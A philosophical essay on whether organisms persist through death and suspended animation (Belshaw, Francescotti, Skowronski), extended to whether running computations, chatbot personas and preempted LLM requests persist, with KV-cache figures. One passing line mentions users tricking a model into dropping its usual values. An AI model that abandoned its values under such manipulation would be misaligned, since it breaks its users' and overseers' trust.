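Belshaw, in *Animals, Identity and Persistence* (2011), replies to Olson more directly. He doubts that the contrast between living things and corpses is so sharp. An oak doesn't die all at once, and a patient whom many doctors would call brain-dead may still digest food and fight infections. Even if the contrast is sharp, it doesn't show that an organism can't continue to exist as a corpse. "Organisms are essentially alive" could mean that every organism must be alive at some time, or that it must be alive whenever it exists. Belshaw thinks many people would accept the weaker claim, but Olson needs the stronger one.

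He agrees with Olson that the suggestion about the causes of an animal's arrangement is a bad one, because it would also allow a woman who died while baking to survive as the cake. His own condition is meant to apply only after death. Something is the animal if it consists of most of the particles the animal had when it died, and they are mostly arranged as they were then. This doesn't imply that a lone finger is the animal, and it isn't meant to cover every case, since a dead animal may lose a good deal of its matter and still exist.

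How much a dead animal can lose before it ceases to exist is vague. But it is just as vague how many connected parts make a broken watch, and nobody infers that a watch ceases to exist when it breaks beyond repair. This comparison won't persuade van Inwagen, who denies that watches exist, but it is a good answer to Olson's complaint that it is hard to say when a dead animal ends.

Olson has objected in correspondence that if the particles of Socrates came together today in their old arrangement, Belshaw's condition would imply that Socrates existed again. Belshaw says he could require the particles to stay in order throughout, but sees no reason to. He disagrees on this point with van Inwagen, who holds that reassembly would produce only a copy.

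### Francescotti's argument

Francescotti thinks that earlier objections to the Termination Thesis fail because they don't make it clear enough that one and the same thing is present before and after death. He therefore borrows a case from Luper to make this clear. A man dies of a heart attack, and his corpse begins to decay before his nephew puts it in a freezer. Centuries later, scientists thaw the corpse and use a machine called the Corpse Reassembler to return every atom to where it was before the heart attack, and the man gets up.

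1. The man who gets up is the man who had the heart attack.
2. Certain relations between the two are enough to make this true. There is an unbroken path through space and time from the living body to the restored one, and the condition of the first causes the condition of the second. The parts change only gradually. At every moment in between, a human body is there, and it is physically possible to repair and revive it. Finally, there is no second man at the end with an equally good claim.
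3. The same relations hold between the man before the heart attack and the corpse, including the corpse as it was decaying before it went into the freezer. So the corpse is the man, and he didn't go out of existence and come back.
4. Now suppose that a second man dies and decays in just the same way for just as long, but that nobody freezes him. Whether a thing exists at a certain time depends only on how things are up to that time, and not on what happens later. The first man existed while his body was decaying, so the second man did too.
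5. Many real people and animals die and decay like the second man. They therefore exist for some time after they die.

The argument includes the second man because somebody might say that the first never really died, since the scientists brought him back. Nobody can say this about the second man, who stays in the morgue until nothing is left of him. He also makes the conclusion apply to the actual world. Without him, a defender of the Termination Thesis could admit that animals might survive death in a world with Corpse Reassemblers but maintain that they don't in ours.

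It would be odd for a man's existence on Tuesday to depend on whether somebody freezes him on Wednesday, so the step from the first man to the second seems sound. The earlier steps are more doubtful. Van Inwagen would deny that the man who gets up is the original, since decay has disrupted the original's life and the machine has only followed a blueprint. Francescotti can reply that there need not be much decay, but van Inwagen holds that quite a small amount is enough to disrupt a life.

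This difficulty doesn't arise for a frozen or dried organism that hasn't decayed, because van Inwagen and nearly everybody else agree that the tardigrade that revives is the one that dried out. If the relations on Francescotti's list explain why it is the same animal, they also hold between the active tardigrade and the dry one, so the animal existed the whole time. The argument is therefore stronger for the existence of stopped organisms than for the existence of dead ones.

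Hoffman and Rosenkrantz can still reply that if there is an animal at the beginning and an animal at the end, these relations make them the same animal, but don't show that there is an animal in between. One of the relations requires a body to exist at every moment, and anyone who thinks stopped particles don't make up anything will deny that there is a body while the particles are stopped. So the argument should worry people who think there is a corpse that isn't the animal, but it has much less force against people who think there are only particles.

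If Feldman, Belshaw or Francescotti is right about corpses, an organism can exist without being alive. It would then be very strange to say that a day-old corpse is still a cat but that an intact frozen cat no longer exists. But Olson, in a passage that Francescotti quotes, says that if we last as corpses, then the features that distinguish us from sticks and stones are "only temporary, and not woven into our inmost being". Belshaw seems content with that, since he thinks that being alive is a phase in an organism's history. He also thinks that the frozen cat is neither living nor a corpse, so he would put it in a third phase.

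### A printed copy of the frozen cat

Skowronski assumes that the frozen cat isn't alive but still exists. However, he offers a counterexample to van Inwagen's widened principle, under which motionless particles are one thing only if their activity constituted a life when they were last changing. In the example, a scientist with an advanced 3-D printer prints an exact duplicate of the frozen cat. Skowronski calls the original Anna and the duplicate Elsa.

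Anna and Elsa are physically indistinguishable, and presumably either would walk off if thawed. But Elsa's particles have never taken part in a life, and they last changed when the printer put them into position. So the widened principle implies that Anna is one thing and Elsa is only a great many particles. It also implies that thawing Anna revives a cat, while thawing Elsa brings one into existence. If the technicians lost track of which was which, no examination would reveal which one was a cat.

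This conflicts with van Inwagen's own duplication principle. According to the principle, if some things compose something, then so do any other things that perfectly duplicate them in their own properties and in their spatial, temporal and causal relations to one another. Van Inwagen says that he has no argument for the principle but that it seems true.

He could reply that Elsa's particles don't duplicate Anna's, because they have a different history. Skowronski therefore distinguishes two readings of the principle. On the synchronic reading, particles are duplicates if they match at a single time. On the diachronic reading, they must also match in their histories. Elsa duplicates Anna synchronically but not diachronically, so the widened principle is safe if the diachronic principle is true and the synchronic one is false. Skowronski concedes this but finds the diachronic principle too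 restrictive. He thinks it odd that Elsa would not be a thing because her particles come from "the bad side of town".

Some facts about the present depend on history. You can't tell whether somebody is an ex-convict by examining their body, and the copy of Lenin's body illustrated the same point about being dead. Van Inwagen could say that making up one thing also depends partly on history. But it seems much more like being bent, which depends only on how a thing is at the time.

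There is another reason to doubt the synchronic principle, though it doesn't help van Inwagen with Elsa. Olson (2002), in *The Ontology of Material Objects*, discusses an argument by Trenton Merricks about a man who is exactly like you except that he has one extra atom. His other atoms match yours. If they made up a conscious being, there would be an enormous number of conscious beings in his place, since we could leave out a different atom each time. Merricks concludes that these atoms don't make up a conscious being, although yours do. If they don't make up anything else either, then particles that match at a time can differ in whether they compose something. But the man's matching atoms are also in different surroundings from yours, because there is an extra atom among them. Anna and Elsa can lie in identical freezers, so even their surroundings needn't differ.

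### Particles that are disposed to live

Skowronski considers several other ways to count both cats. If frozen cats are alive, as van Inwagen is inclined to think, the original answer on composition covers Anna and Elsa, but this doesn't help people who think frozen cats aren't alive. We could also say that particles compose something if their activity constitutes a life or a cryptobiotic state. Skowronski finds this ad hoc. He also worries that if cryptobiosis is a sort of temporary death, this change goes against the spirit of a view on which there are no corpses.

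He prefers to start from the thought that the cats would be alive if they weren't frozen. On his first version, some particles compose something if their activity constitutes a life, or if it would do so in conditions favorable to life. This counts far too many collections of particles as composing something. Suppose somebody takes Anna apart, particle by particle, and sorts her into piles. If we put the particles back together correctly, their activity would constitute a life again, so the principle implies that the piles already make up one thing. It implies the same about the raw material in the printer before the scientist has printed anything. It may even imply that Elsa has existed for as long as her particles have, wherever they were.

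Skowronski therefore adds that the particles must be such that they would constitute a life *given their properties and their relations to one another*. This excludes the piles, which would still be piles in favorable conditions. He can also drop the clause about actually constituting a life, since particles that do so must already be in favorable conditions. The remaining condition closely resembles a common account of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped. So he shortens it to say that some particles compose something if and only if they "are disposed to engage in activity that constitutes a life".

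Philosophers disagree about what dispositions are. A fragile glass packed in foam wouldn't break if somebody dropped it, so the simple account of fragility needs at least some repair. On one alternative, a thing has a disposition if it would behave in the relevant way in a suitable proportion of cases, and on another it only has to be able to behave that way. Skowronski argues that he doesn't have to choose an account, because Anna's particles and Elsa's are duplicates, so on any of these accounts either both are disposed to live or neither is. A frozen corpse's particles would rot if we thawed them, so they presumably aren't disposed to live, and the proposal can also distinguish the corpse from the cat without relying on the past.

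Skowronski's proposal works less well for the animals that started the debate. A dry tardigrade can't metabolize until it absorbs water, so the particles it has while dry will never constitute a life by themselves. If the proposal requires them to do so, it implies that the frozen cat exists and the dry tardigrade doesn't. Requiring only that the particles be disposed to *join in* activity that constitutes a life would be too weak, because the particles in a saucer of milk are disposed to do that when a cat is nearby to drink it, and van Inwagen certainly doesn't want to count the milk as a thing. Skowronski might be able to find a requirement in between, perhaps one that specifies how much the particles may add from outside and which of them must stay in place.

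Skowronski's proposal also raises the question of what makes Elsa the same thing from one day to the next. It implies that there is an organism, or at least a thing with many parts, in her freezer on Monday and again on Tuesday. If nobody ever thaws Elsa, she never has a life, so van Inwagen's principle Life can't explain why the thing there on Tuesday would be the same one. The obvious explanation is that the same particles are still there in the same arrangement, which is roughly what Belshaw says about dead animals.

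## Whether a running computation can play the part of a life

For van Inwagen, a life unites a cat's particles and makes it the same cat over time. His critics mostly ask whether something else, such as an undisturbed arrangement of the particles, can do this while the life is stopped. For programs, the first question is whether running does either of these things.

Somebody who compares computing with living may mean any of three things. The strongest is the life claim, that a running computation literally is a life, with electrical activity in place of chemistry. If so, van Inwagen's answer on composition implies that the particles taking part in it make up an organism. According to the weaker dependence claim, a program isn't alive, but a program, or a mind that runs on a computer, exists only while its computation is going on, much as an organism exists only during its life according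 to the strict life condition. According to the capacity claim, the program or mind exists as long as something is able to run it, even if nothing is running it. Gilmore's computer that is switched off but in working order has this ability.

The life claim is true only if computations have all three of van Inwagen's marks. The dependence claim can be true without some of them, since many things depend on an activity that isn't a life. A fountain's jet, for example, exists only while the pump drives it, but it isn't alive. Still, if a program's identity over time comes from its computation, there should be a reasonably clear answer to whether two stretches of computing belong to the same computation.

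### Van Inwagen on computers and thinking

Van Inwagen would reject the dependence and capacity claims because he thinks there are no computers. At most, some simples "virtually" make one up (Atkinson quotes the word from him). If there was no computer at t1, there is no point in asking whether it still exists at t2.

Van Inwagen could still ask whether the adding at t3 belongs to the same event as the adding at t1. He offers no theory of events, but he needs events, because lives are events. His answer on composition allows the adding to be an event in which many simples take part, as a storm is. He would deny only that this event keeps any *thing* in existence.

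He has another reason to insist on this when the program supposedly has a mind. Simples can do a lot together without making up anything. They can hold up a vase where we see a table, for example. Van Inwagen argues that thinking is different. In the version of the argument that Atkinson takes from the philosopher Paul Anders, thinking requires a "unified and organised interaction of parts" that simples can't produce merely by coming together. You think, so you exist and have parts. If we apply this to computers, we get a short argument:

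1. Any material thing that thinks is a single thing with parts.
2. Simples make up a single thing only if their activity constitutes a life.
3. The activity of the simples in a computer doesn't constitute a life.
4. So the simples in a computer don't make up anything that thinks.

This argument doesn't depend on how clever the computer seems. But the argument doesn't rule out thinking machines altogether, because step 3 would be false of a machine whose activity was a life, and that machine would be an organism. So on van Inwagen's principles, a digital mind has to be a digital organism, which could exist only if the life claim is true.

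Even in humans, Anders seems to value the brain's processing for what it does for the body. On his account, the brain matters because it holds the information that directs the organism's life. A program might process as much information as a brain does, but without a body to regulate, it doesn't have that role.

People who believe that there are artefacts, such as watches and computers, reject step 2. They can say that some parts make up a computer because somebody has joined them so that they work together, which is close to Locke's view of the watch. Van Inwagen could answer that these parts work together only for their builders' purposes, while a cat's organs would work together even if nobody had ever thought about cats. That is a real difference, but it isn't obvious why an outside purpose can't unite some parts. Gilmore assumes without argument that there are toasters.

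Accepting that computers exist doesn't settle whether the run of the adding program exists at t2, though. If there are computers, this one certainly exists then, because it is playing music. But the run is something less solid than a watch, and consists in what a machine is doing or storing.

### Whether a computation maintains itself

The adding program meets part of Zimmerman's condition for an organism that maintains itself. While it runs, each state of the machine directly causes the next. The total 1,653 and the number 58 produce the total 1,711, which nobody has to enter from outside. But nothing in this process keeps the program going. The power supply keeps the voltages up, and the scheduler controls whether the program gets the processor. The main memory of most computers would soon lose its contents if special circuits didn't keep rewriting them, and those circuits work the same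 way for the adding program and the music player. In this way the program resembles the fountain's jet. Its own instructions also stop it when it reaches 5,050, whereas a cat's life has no final result to reach.

Needing electricity doesn't disqualify the program from being alive, since animals need food, but a living thing's upkeep has to happen inside it. A defender of the life claim could therefore draw the boundary around the whole computer, including its scheduler and memory circuits. This helps because the memory circuits do something a little like metabolism, replacing the charge that leaks from each memory cell while the stored pattern stays the same. But then the candidate for being alive is the computer, and the adding program is only one of the things it does.

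Gilmore's requirement that a living thing use matter and energy to maintain *itself* is harder to meet. Among other things, the living thing must repair itself and keep a fairly stable large-scale structure while its matter changes gradually and almost continuously. A chip takes in energy and gives off heat, but it uses the energy for switching and can't replace a worn-out transistor. Gilmore deliberately leaves open exactly which processes count, but they have to maintain the thing in this way.

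The best case for counting a running computation as a life would be a program that maintains itself by checking its memory for errors, paying for its own electricity and moving to a new machine before the old one fails. Over the years all its matter would be replaced while its structure lasted. This would happen in jumps, whereas a cat replaces its matter gradually, but the program would still be maintaining something. However, it would come close to being alive because of the repairs, not because of the computing, since a program that only added numbers would be computing just as much. So ordinary computation isn't a life, and if some future computation is one, it won't be because it is a computation.

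This suggests that a program depends on its computation more as the jet depends on the pumped water than as a cat depends on its life. It doesn't affect the dependence claim itself.

### One chip, many programs

Programs that take turns on a processor don't violate jealousy, the rule that the same simples can't constitute two lives at once. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are a better test. They usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a single GPU can process several people's conversations in parallel. The conversations share the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds.

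A defender can answer that each conversation has some data of its own in memory, so the two groups of particles overlap without coinciding. This is compatible with jealousy, as it is for a cat and one of its cells. Conjoined twins also share some of their particles, and that doesn't make them one organism.

The more serious problem is that one physical process can carry out two computations. Take a tiny circuit that puts out a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If a high voltage means "yes", the circuit computes "and", because it outputs yes only when both inputs are yes. If a low voltage means "yes", the same circuit computes "or", because it outputs yes when at least one input is yes. A larger and more familiar example is a computer running a game on an imitation of an old games console. The imitation and the game are different programs, but it is hard to find anything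 in the chip that runs the game and isn't also running the imitation.

The defender could say that such cases involve one activity that we can describe in two ways. But then, if a program's existence depends on its computation, it seems to depend partly on how somebody reads the voltages, and a cat's life doesn't depend on how anybody describes it. Or the defender could admit that there are two computations and give up jealousy. Waves exist even though they aren't jealous either. This seems the better choice, though it gives up the life claim for good and leaves two things sharing the same matter, which is what bothered Olson about living bodies and animals.

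### Copies and forks

It is clear what counts as one cat's life partly because that life follows one path through space and time, but computations can branch. Many operating systems let a running program copy itself, which programmers call forking. The copy starts with the same memory contents and continues from the same place in the instructions. It is still fairly clear which program is the original, because the system leaves it where it was, under its old identification number, and gives the copy a new one. The original continues, like a yeast cell that has budded.

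It is less clear what happens when neither branch is a better continuation than the other. Suppose a technician saves the state of the adding program just after 57, shuts down the machine and loads the state onto two identical machines, which both arrive at 5,050. The defender can borrow van Inwagen's rule for amoebas and say that the old computation ended and two new ones began. But if the technician had loaded only one machine, the old computation would presumably have continued there. Oddly, then, whether the computation on one machine is the old one depends on whether the technician also loads the other.

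*The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper about the identities that AI systems might adopt, treats branching as a basic difference between these systems and humans. The paper says people can pause an AI for any length of time, copy it, run the copies side by side, merge them imperfectly and roll them back to earlier states. Chatbot users roll an AI back whenever they return to an earlier message and write something else. But the paper also says these differences are avoidable. At the extreme, a law could require an AI to run on only one robot body and prohibit anyone from pausing or copying it.

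This gives the defender a good reply, because a run that nobody copies has as clear a history as a cat does. The possibility of copying the run shouldn't matter, since Skowronski's printer can copy a cat. Organisms seem better individuated mainly because nobody has such a printer. So computations can have this mark, the one the dependence claim needs most, but only where people don't branch them or where a convention, such as the identification number, determines which branch is the original.

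### What the thing would be

It is obvious which thing depends on which activity in the adding program, but not in a chatbot. *The Artificial Self* gives six answers to what somebody is talking to when they use one: the weights, a character or persona, one conversation, the model together with its tools and memory, a succession of related models, and all the copies running at one time. Beckmann and Butlin ask which processes in a language model belong to the same mind, if there are minds there. They call this the individuation problem, and recent answers to it include most of the things that could play the organism's part.

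The model itself is a poor candidate. Beckmann and Butlin report that David Chalmers rejects it because it is an abstract object that might never run anywhere, it doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different conversations that we can't give it one coherent set of beliefs and desires. The first reason is the most relevant here, because if the model exists whether or not anything runs it, no computation does for it what a life does for a cat.

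A physical instance, meaning particular hardware running the model, exists only while the model is running. But it doesn't match what we talk to, because successive steps of one conversation may run on machines in New York, Texas and California, each of which is also serving other people.

Many philosophers therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the hardware is. Beckmann and Butlin trace the reasoning to a distinction by Shiller. We could start with a physical system and ask whether it has the right organization, or we could start with a pattern of activity and let it determine which hardware belongs to it. Van Inwagen takes something like the second approach with organisms. He begins with a life and counts as the cat's parts whatever simples are caught up in it, rather than beginning with a cat-shaped lump and asking whether it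 is alive. If we apply his method to computers, setting aside his own view of them, we get the virtual instance.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we are talking to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, and that they are virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads". A thread differs from a virtual instance when a system sends an easy question to a fast model and the next, harder one to a slower model. That makes two virtual instances but one thread, because the second model takes over the conversation from the first. Chalmers wants an entity that lasts through a conversation, and a thread does so by definition. But a thread may be spread over several models as well as several machines.

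Beckmann and Butlin think the candidates should also include personas, which they define as stable dispositional profiles that we can recognize again and interpret as characters. They add personas because a virtual instance can change character partway through, for example when a user tricks it into dropping its usual values. Some evidence also suggests that personas correspond to something inside the models. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and averaged the models' internal activity in each role. In one model, the activity had more than 4,000 dimensions, but four directions explained 70 percent of the variance between roles. In all three models, the direction that explained the most variance ran from roles close to the usual helpful assistant to roles such as ghosts and demons.

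A persona in this sense is a profile that many conversations can share. A life is a particular event that can't recur, so a profile can't play the part of one. Beckmann and Butlin's instance-persona comes closer because it ties the profile to one virtual instance, and so to a single stretch of computing.

### Whether anybody is there throughout a conversation

Jonathan Birch doubts that a single mind lasts through a conversation with a chatbot. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes a 2025 passage in which he says that "every step in your conversation is a separate processing event". Ten exchanges might involve ten implementations of the model in ten data centers. He allows that there could be momentary mental states in a single forward pass, the calculation that produces one token (a word or piece of a word). But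 he thinks that only a written record connects the steps, and that this is too little to make one lasting mind. He calls users' impression that they are talking to one lasting partner the persisting interlocutor illusion. He compares the situation to seeing a different doctor at each appointment, each with the previous doctor's notes.

Keeling and Street reply that two runs of one model are less like two doctors than like a doctor and a perfect duplicate with the same memories and dispositions, and that it is much more tempting to say the duplicate's mind continues the first doctor's. They admit that this reply doesn't help when different models produce different parts of the conversation, so they also argue that Birch looks for the character in the wrong place. In their view, it emerges in the exchange between the user and whatever models are answering, not inside any model.

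They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea that something has a mind if we can predict it efficiently and reliably only by attributing beliefs and desires to it. On this view, a mind is a pattern that is real in the way a glider is real in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A glider is a small shape that crosses the grid, made up of different cells as it moves.

Keeling and Street recognize that this could count too many things as minds. Suppose Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons, and Roberta plays a ruthless queen. Callum can predict the queen's next move from what the queen wants. But he could do as well or better by thinking about Roberta, who wants to have a good time and has ideas about how queens behave, so there is no need to count the queen as another mind. They argue that a chatbot has no equivalent of Roberta, because the model has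 no coherent psychology apart from the character. The character also differs from Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways who guessed separately at Wilson's thoughts would have no reason to agree, whereas a chatbot's answers can show that guesses about the character's thoughts are wrong.

They argue that characters plausibly have lasting minds if Dennett's view is true, though they don't argue that it is. This is enough to show that Birch can't make his case from the number of data centers alone. But if they are right, the character depends on an activity that includes the user's typing, and it would be strange for a life to need another organism to carry on half of it. The lasting thing they have found is much less like an organism than a virtual instance is.

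Beckmann and Butlin answer Birch by describing how a language model works internally. For each token it processes, the model stores two sets of numbers in the KV cache, one that indicates what kind of information is there and one that contains the information. At every later token, the model searches the cache and draws on whatever is relevant. In Llama 3 70B, which is at most a twentieth the size of the largest models, the calculation at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

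The cache carries some information that doesn't appear in the text. Researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming line. Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a pattern representing "rabbit" was already active before it wrote the first word. Something like an intention therefore lasted from one forward pass to the next. This shows that Birch's description leaves something out, at least while a conversation stays on one machine.

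The case is less clear when the conversation moves to another server. Copying the cache there takes a lot of resources, so the new server usually builds its own by rereading the transcript. If it runs the same model, the result is almost identical, apart from tiny rounding differences. Beckmann and Butlin accept that we could describe this either as one virtual instance whose states the system sometimes reconstructs or as several instances in a row. But, as Birch said, only a transcript crosses from Virginia to Texas, and the "rabbit" reappears there because an identical model will compute it again. If a different model takes over, it may end the line with "habit" instead. For that reason Beckmann and Butlin reject Chalmers's thread and say that such a conversation contains successive minds.

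Birch has since replied to them in *Digital minds and effort levels: a problem for the 'virtual instance' view*, a post on the Substack of Robert Long, who works on AI welfare. Whit quotes parts of the post in *The Formula* in order to attack it. Many chatbots let the user choose how much effort the model puts into an answer, and changing the setting can force the system to rebuild the cache under slightly different conditions. The quoted passages suggest a dilemma. If any such change ends the virtual instance, chatbots are as fragile as Ming vases, and Birch expects that users who are attached to them will begin to fear adjusting anything. If the instance survives as long as it plausibly continues the same conversation as the same character, its survival again depends on a standard that Birch thinks is "clearly insufficient" in other cases.

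Whit, who has a long-term relationship with a chatbot called Cal, replies that the characters are sturdier than Birch thinks. Whit can reliably get Cal back by giving the same model a journal that Cal has written. But this is one person's experience, and it is about recognizing a character, which Birch doesn't deny that users can do. Birch's dilemma still seems to be a good one. Changes to a computation range from a rebuild with rounding errors, through new settings, to a different model, and nothing in the computation marks the point at which one instance becomes another. Van Inwagen faces a similar scale with a body that has decayed for fifteen minutes, but the problem arises more often with computations, because people change settings all the time and hardly ever revive slightly decayed bodies.

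### Ingredients that are never active together

There is a further difficulty for agents, which combine a language model with instructions, tools and an external memory. The model in such an agent keeps nothing between one calculation and the next except what is in its input, so the agent's identity has to come from outside each time. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, propose a way to measure how well this works. They treat an identity as a list of ingredients, such as a name, a role and a rule about privacy, and an ingredient is active at a step if it is present in a way that can affect what the agent does next. They then divide the agent's history into short windows of several steps and give it two scores:

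- The weak score is the share of windows in which every ingredient is active at some step or other.
- The strong score is the share of windows in which there is at least one step when all the ingredients are active together.

The strong score can't be higher than the weak one, and it can be much lower. Suppose an agent has two ingredients, one active at even-numbered steps and the other at odd-numbered steps. Every window of two steps contains both, so the weak score is 1. But they are never active together, so the strong score is 0. This agent could correctly describe its role and its privacy rule if asked about each separately, but it would fail any task that required applying both at once. Perrier and Bennett call this the difference between talking like a stable self and being organized like one.

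The strong score is clearly the one that matters for an agent that has to obey a safety rule while it pursues a goal. It is less clear that this score measures whether one thing persists, because a cat persists without breathing in and out at the same moment, and its life consists largely of processes that take turns.

Their definition of "active" also bears on the capacity claim. If the privacy rule is only in the agent's external memory and the agent hasn't fetched it for the present step, Perrier and Bennett count it as stored and inactive. Someone who accepts the capacity claim would say the rule is still part of the agent, because the agent can fetch it. Perrier and Bennett have a practical reason for their stricter count, since a rule the agent hasn't fetched can't stop it from giving away somebody's address.

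## What becomes of a preempted computation on each view

When a server preempts a language model's answer, the whole computation stops, sometimes for minutes, whereas an agent can carry on while its privacy rule sits in storage for a step or two. The stopped computation is a request, meaning one prompt together with the answer the model is writing. Like a run of the adding program, a request has a beginning, a history and an end.

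### How a server halts a request

Servers preempt requests mostly because they run out of memory. The KV cache grows with every token and has to be in the GPU's fast memory while the model is using it. When a server generates many long answers at once, their caches don't all fit.

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving*, replayed 399 olympiad mathematics problems, whose answers had a median length of 17,089 tokens. With each of three existing systems, more than a fifth of the requests stalled for over a minute, and the longest stall lasted 11 to 14 minutes. In a separate test with less memory, one request stopped for 21.5 seconds, produced 28 tokens and stopped for another 26.3 seconds.

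There are several things a server can do with the cache of a halted request.

vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can keep the cache in place during a pause. vLLM's *Async Reinforcement Learning* describes a pause that leaves requests "frozen in the queue" until the operator resumes them. If the operator also chooses not to clear the cache, it stays in the GPU's memory. One of vLLM's test scripts pauses a server for three seconds in the middle of an answer and checks for a matching delay in the text's output.

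**The server can move the cache** to the computer's main memory, give the space on the GPU to other requests and later copy the cache back. In *Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers*, Yildiz, Spadaccino and colleagues (2026) interrupted a 7,000-token job at various points and moved its cache to main memory. They then removed the model from the GPU and checked that almost nothing was left there. After running another job, they reloaded the first model, restored the cache and let the first job continue. Most of the delay came from reloading the model, not from moving the cache. vLLM can also send a cache to a disk or another machine, as Ozeri, Harnik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tiered KV Cache Offloading in vLLM*.

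The server can discard the cache and keep only the text so far. When there is room again, the model processes that text and builds a new cache. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* gives this as the default when memory runs out. The scheduler in *Stream2LLM* (2026) instead estimates how long moving the cache and recomputing it would each take, and picks the faster. The choice depends partly on the hardware, since recomputing that takes 50 milliseconds on one GPU may take 200 on an older one.

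If the server crashes because of a power failure, it loses everything in the GPU's memory and the main memory, including the cache, the model's weights and the queue of requests. The deepest level of vLLM's "sleep mode" discards the cache and the weights on purpose, and the server can reload the weights afterwards. A request may survive a crash in one sense, because many chatbots show their answers as they write them. If somebody still has the text and sends it back, the server can recompute the cache. The request is lost completely only if no copy of the text survives.

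### The size of a saved state

Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates how much cache each token needs in Meta's Llama 3 70B. For each token, each of the model's 80 layers stores 8 sets of 128 numbers for the keys and as many for the values, the two kinds of numbers in the cache. Each number takes 2 bytes, so a token needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB.

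Suppose a server halts a request when the prompt and the answer come to 2,150 tokens.

- The cache takes up 2,150 × 0.33 MB, or about 0.7 GB.
- Moving it at 25 GB per second takes about 28 milliseconds.
- Recomputing it at 5,000 tokens per second takes 0.43 seconds, about 15 times as long.

Both speeds are assumed round numbers. Shi and colleagues measured transfers at 46 to 52 GB per second on recent GPUs, which would halve the 28-millisecond transfer time. The model's weights total 140 GB, 200 times the size of this cache, so it isn't surprising that Yildiz and colleagues found reloading them so slow.

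Llama 3 dates from 2024, but Sebastian Raschka gives figures for newer models whose weights anyone can download. Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, needs 82,688 bytes of cache per token, so the same request would need 0.18 GB, which takes 7 milliseconds to move. Google's Gemma 4 31B needs 870,400 bytes per token if it keeps its whole cache, so the request would need 1.9 GB, which takes 75 milliseconds. The example is therefore still of the right order of magnitude, though current models differ by a factor of ten or more.

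Recomputing rebuilds the cache by a different process from the one that first produced it. In Shi and colleagues' tests, a model typically took about 40 milliseconds per token, so writing 2,000 tokens took about 80 seconds. The model can rebuild the cache in under half a second because the text already exists and it can process many tokens at once. The rebuilt cache contains almost the same numbers as the original.

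### The verdicts

Philosophers developed these views for organisms, so to apply them here we have to replace "life" with "computation" in each principle. We also have to assume, contrary to van Inwagen, that a request is a thing.

The views address different questions. The strict life condition, intermittent existence and Skowronski's dispositional repair are about whether the request exists while it is stopped. Van Inwagen's distinction between suspended and disrupted lives is mainly about whether the request that continues is the old one. Feldman's final definition is about whether the request has died, and the capacity view is about whether it still counts as live.

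| View | Kept in place | Moved and copied back | Discarded and rebuilt from the text | Crash with everything lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict life condition | Doesn't exist while stopped | Doesn't exist while stopped | Doesn't exist while stopped | Doesn't exist |
| Van Inwagen's suspended life | Suspended, so the old request resumes | Disrupted if matter counts, suspended if organization does | Disrupted, so a new request begins | Disrupted |
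| Feldman's final definition | Not dead | Not dead, if a copy can be the old request | Not dead, if a rebuilt request can be the old one | Not dead, on the same condition |
| Capacity view | Live | Live, if the saved copy is part of the request | Live, if the text is enough of the request | Not live |
| Dispositional repair | Exists | Exists, if main memory and GPU count together | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
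| Intermittent existence | Gone, then back | Gone, then back, if a copy can be the old request | Gone, then back, if a rebuilt request can be the old one | Gone for good |

All the verdicts in the table are inferred from the principles, and none was stated about requests by the principle's author. Gilmore comes close when he compares a stopped organism to a computer that is off but in working order. On the capacity view, this comparison supports calling a request live if the server keeps it in place. Beckmann and Butlin state a view about a cache rebuilt on a new server, but their view allows either answer.

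Under the strict life condition, a request does not exist while it is halted, whether it has been paused for three seconds or its machine has been wiped. The condition also leaves open whether the request that continues is the old one. Intermittent existence adds that the old request can come back, but it needs some other principle to determine when that has happened, which is why its row contains so many conditions.

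On van Inwagen's view, discarding the cache disrupts the computation because the text that remains is only a blueprint. The text and the weights are enough to rebuild nearly every number, but he thinks even a perfect reassembly by God would produce a different man. Somebody might reply that the request itself produced much of the text, so perhaps the text is the request's organization in a very compact form rather than an outsider's description, and rebuilding the cache is like adding water to a dry tardigrade. I doubt the comparison holds, because a dry tardigrade still has all its organs, while the text is about ten kilobytes and the cache was 0.7 GB.

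vLLM's own bookkeeping doesn't settle the matter. If an operator freezes a request and clears its cache, the request keeps its place in the queue and continues as the same request. If the operator aborts it instead, vLLM returns the partial text, which the user can submit again as part of a new prompt. The server then counts it as a new request and numbers its tokens from zero. In both cases the text survives and the model recomputes the cache, so the difference is only in the records.

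On Feldman's final definition, death requires that living again become physically impossible. Wiping a memory chip doesn't make it physically impossible for the chip to hold the same values later, because somebody could write them back in, if only by an astronomically lucky guess. So if a request with the old values would be the old request, the old request didn't die in the crash, even though nothing of it is left. Gilmore's damaged bacterium raised the same problem, but most of the bacterium was still in the dish.

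We could avoid this by saying that a request with rewritten values is never the old one. But then the request dies when the server discards its cache, and perhaps even when the server moves the cache. Either way, we can't apply Feldman's definition until we know what it would take for the old request to return.

The capacity view is easy to apply to a request that stays in place, because nothing needs repair and the request only has to get its turn. It is harder to apply when the cache has to be rebuilt. On Gilmore's account a lost capacity is hard to regain, but a server routinely rebuilds a cache in half a second, which suggests the request never lost the capacity. However, the capacity is also supposed to be internal, and the server does the rebuilding. The request may still have the capacity if it consists of its text and whatever the model computes from it, but it has lost the capacity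 if the cache is an essential part of it.

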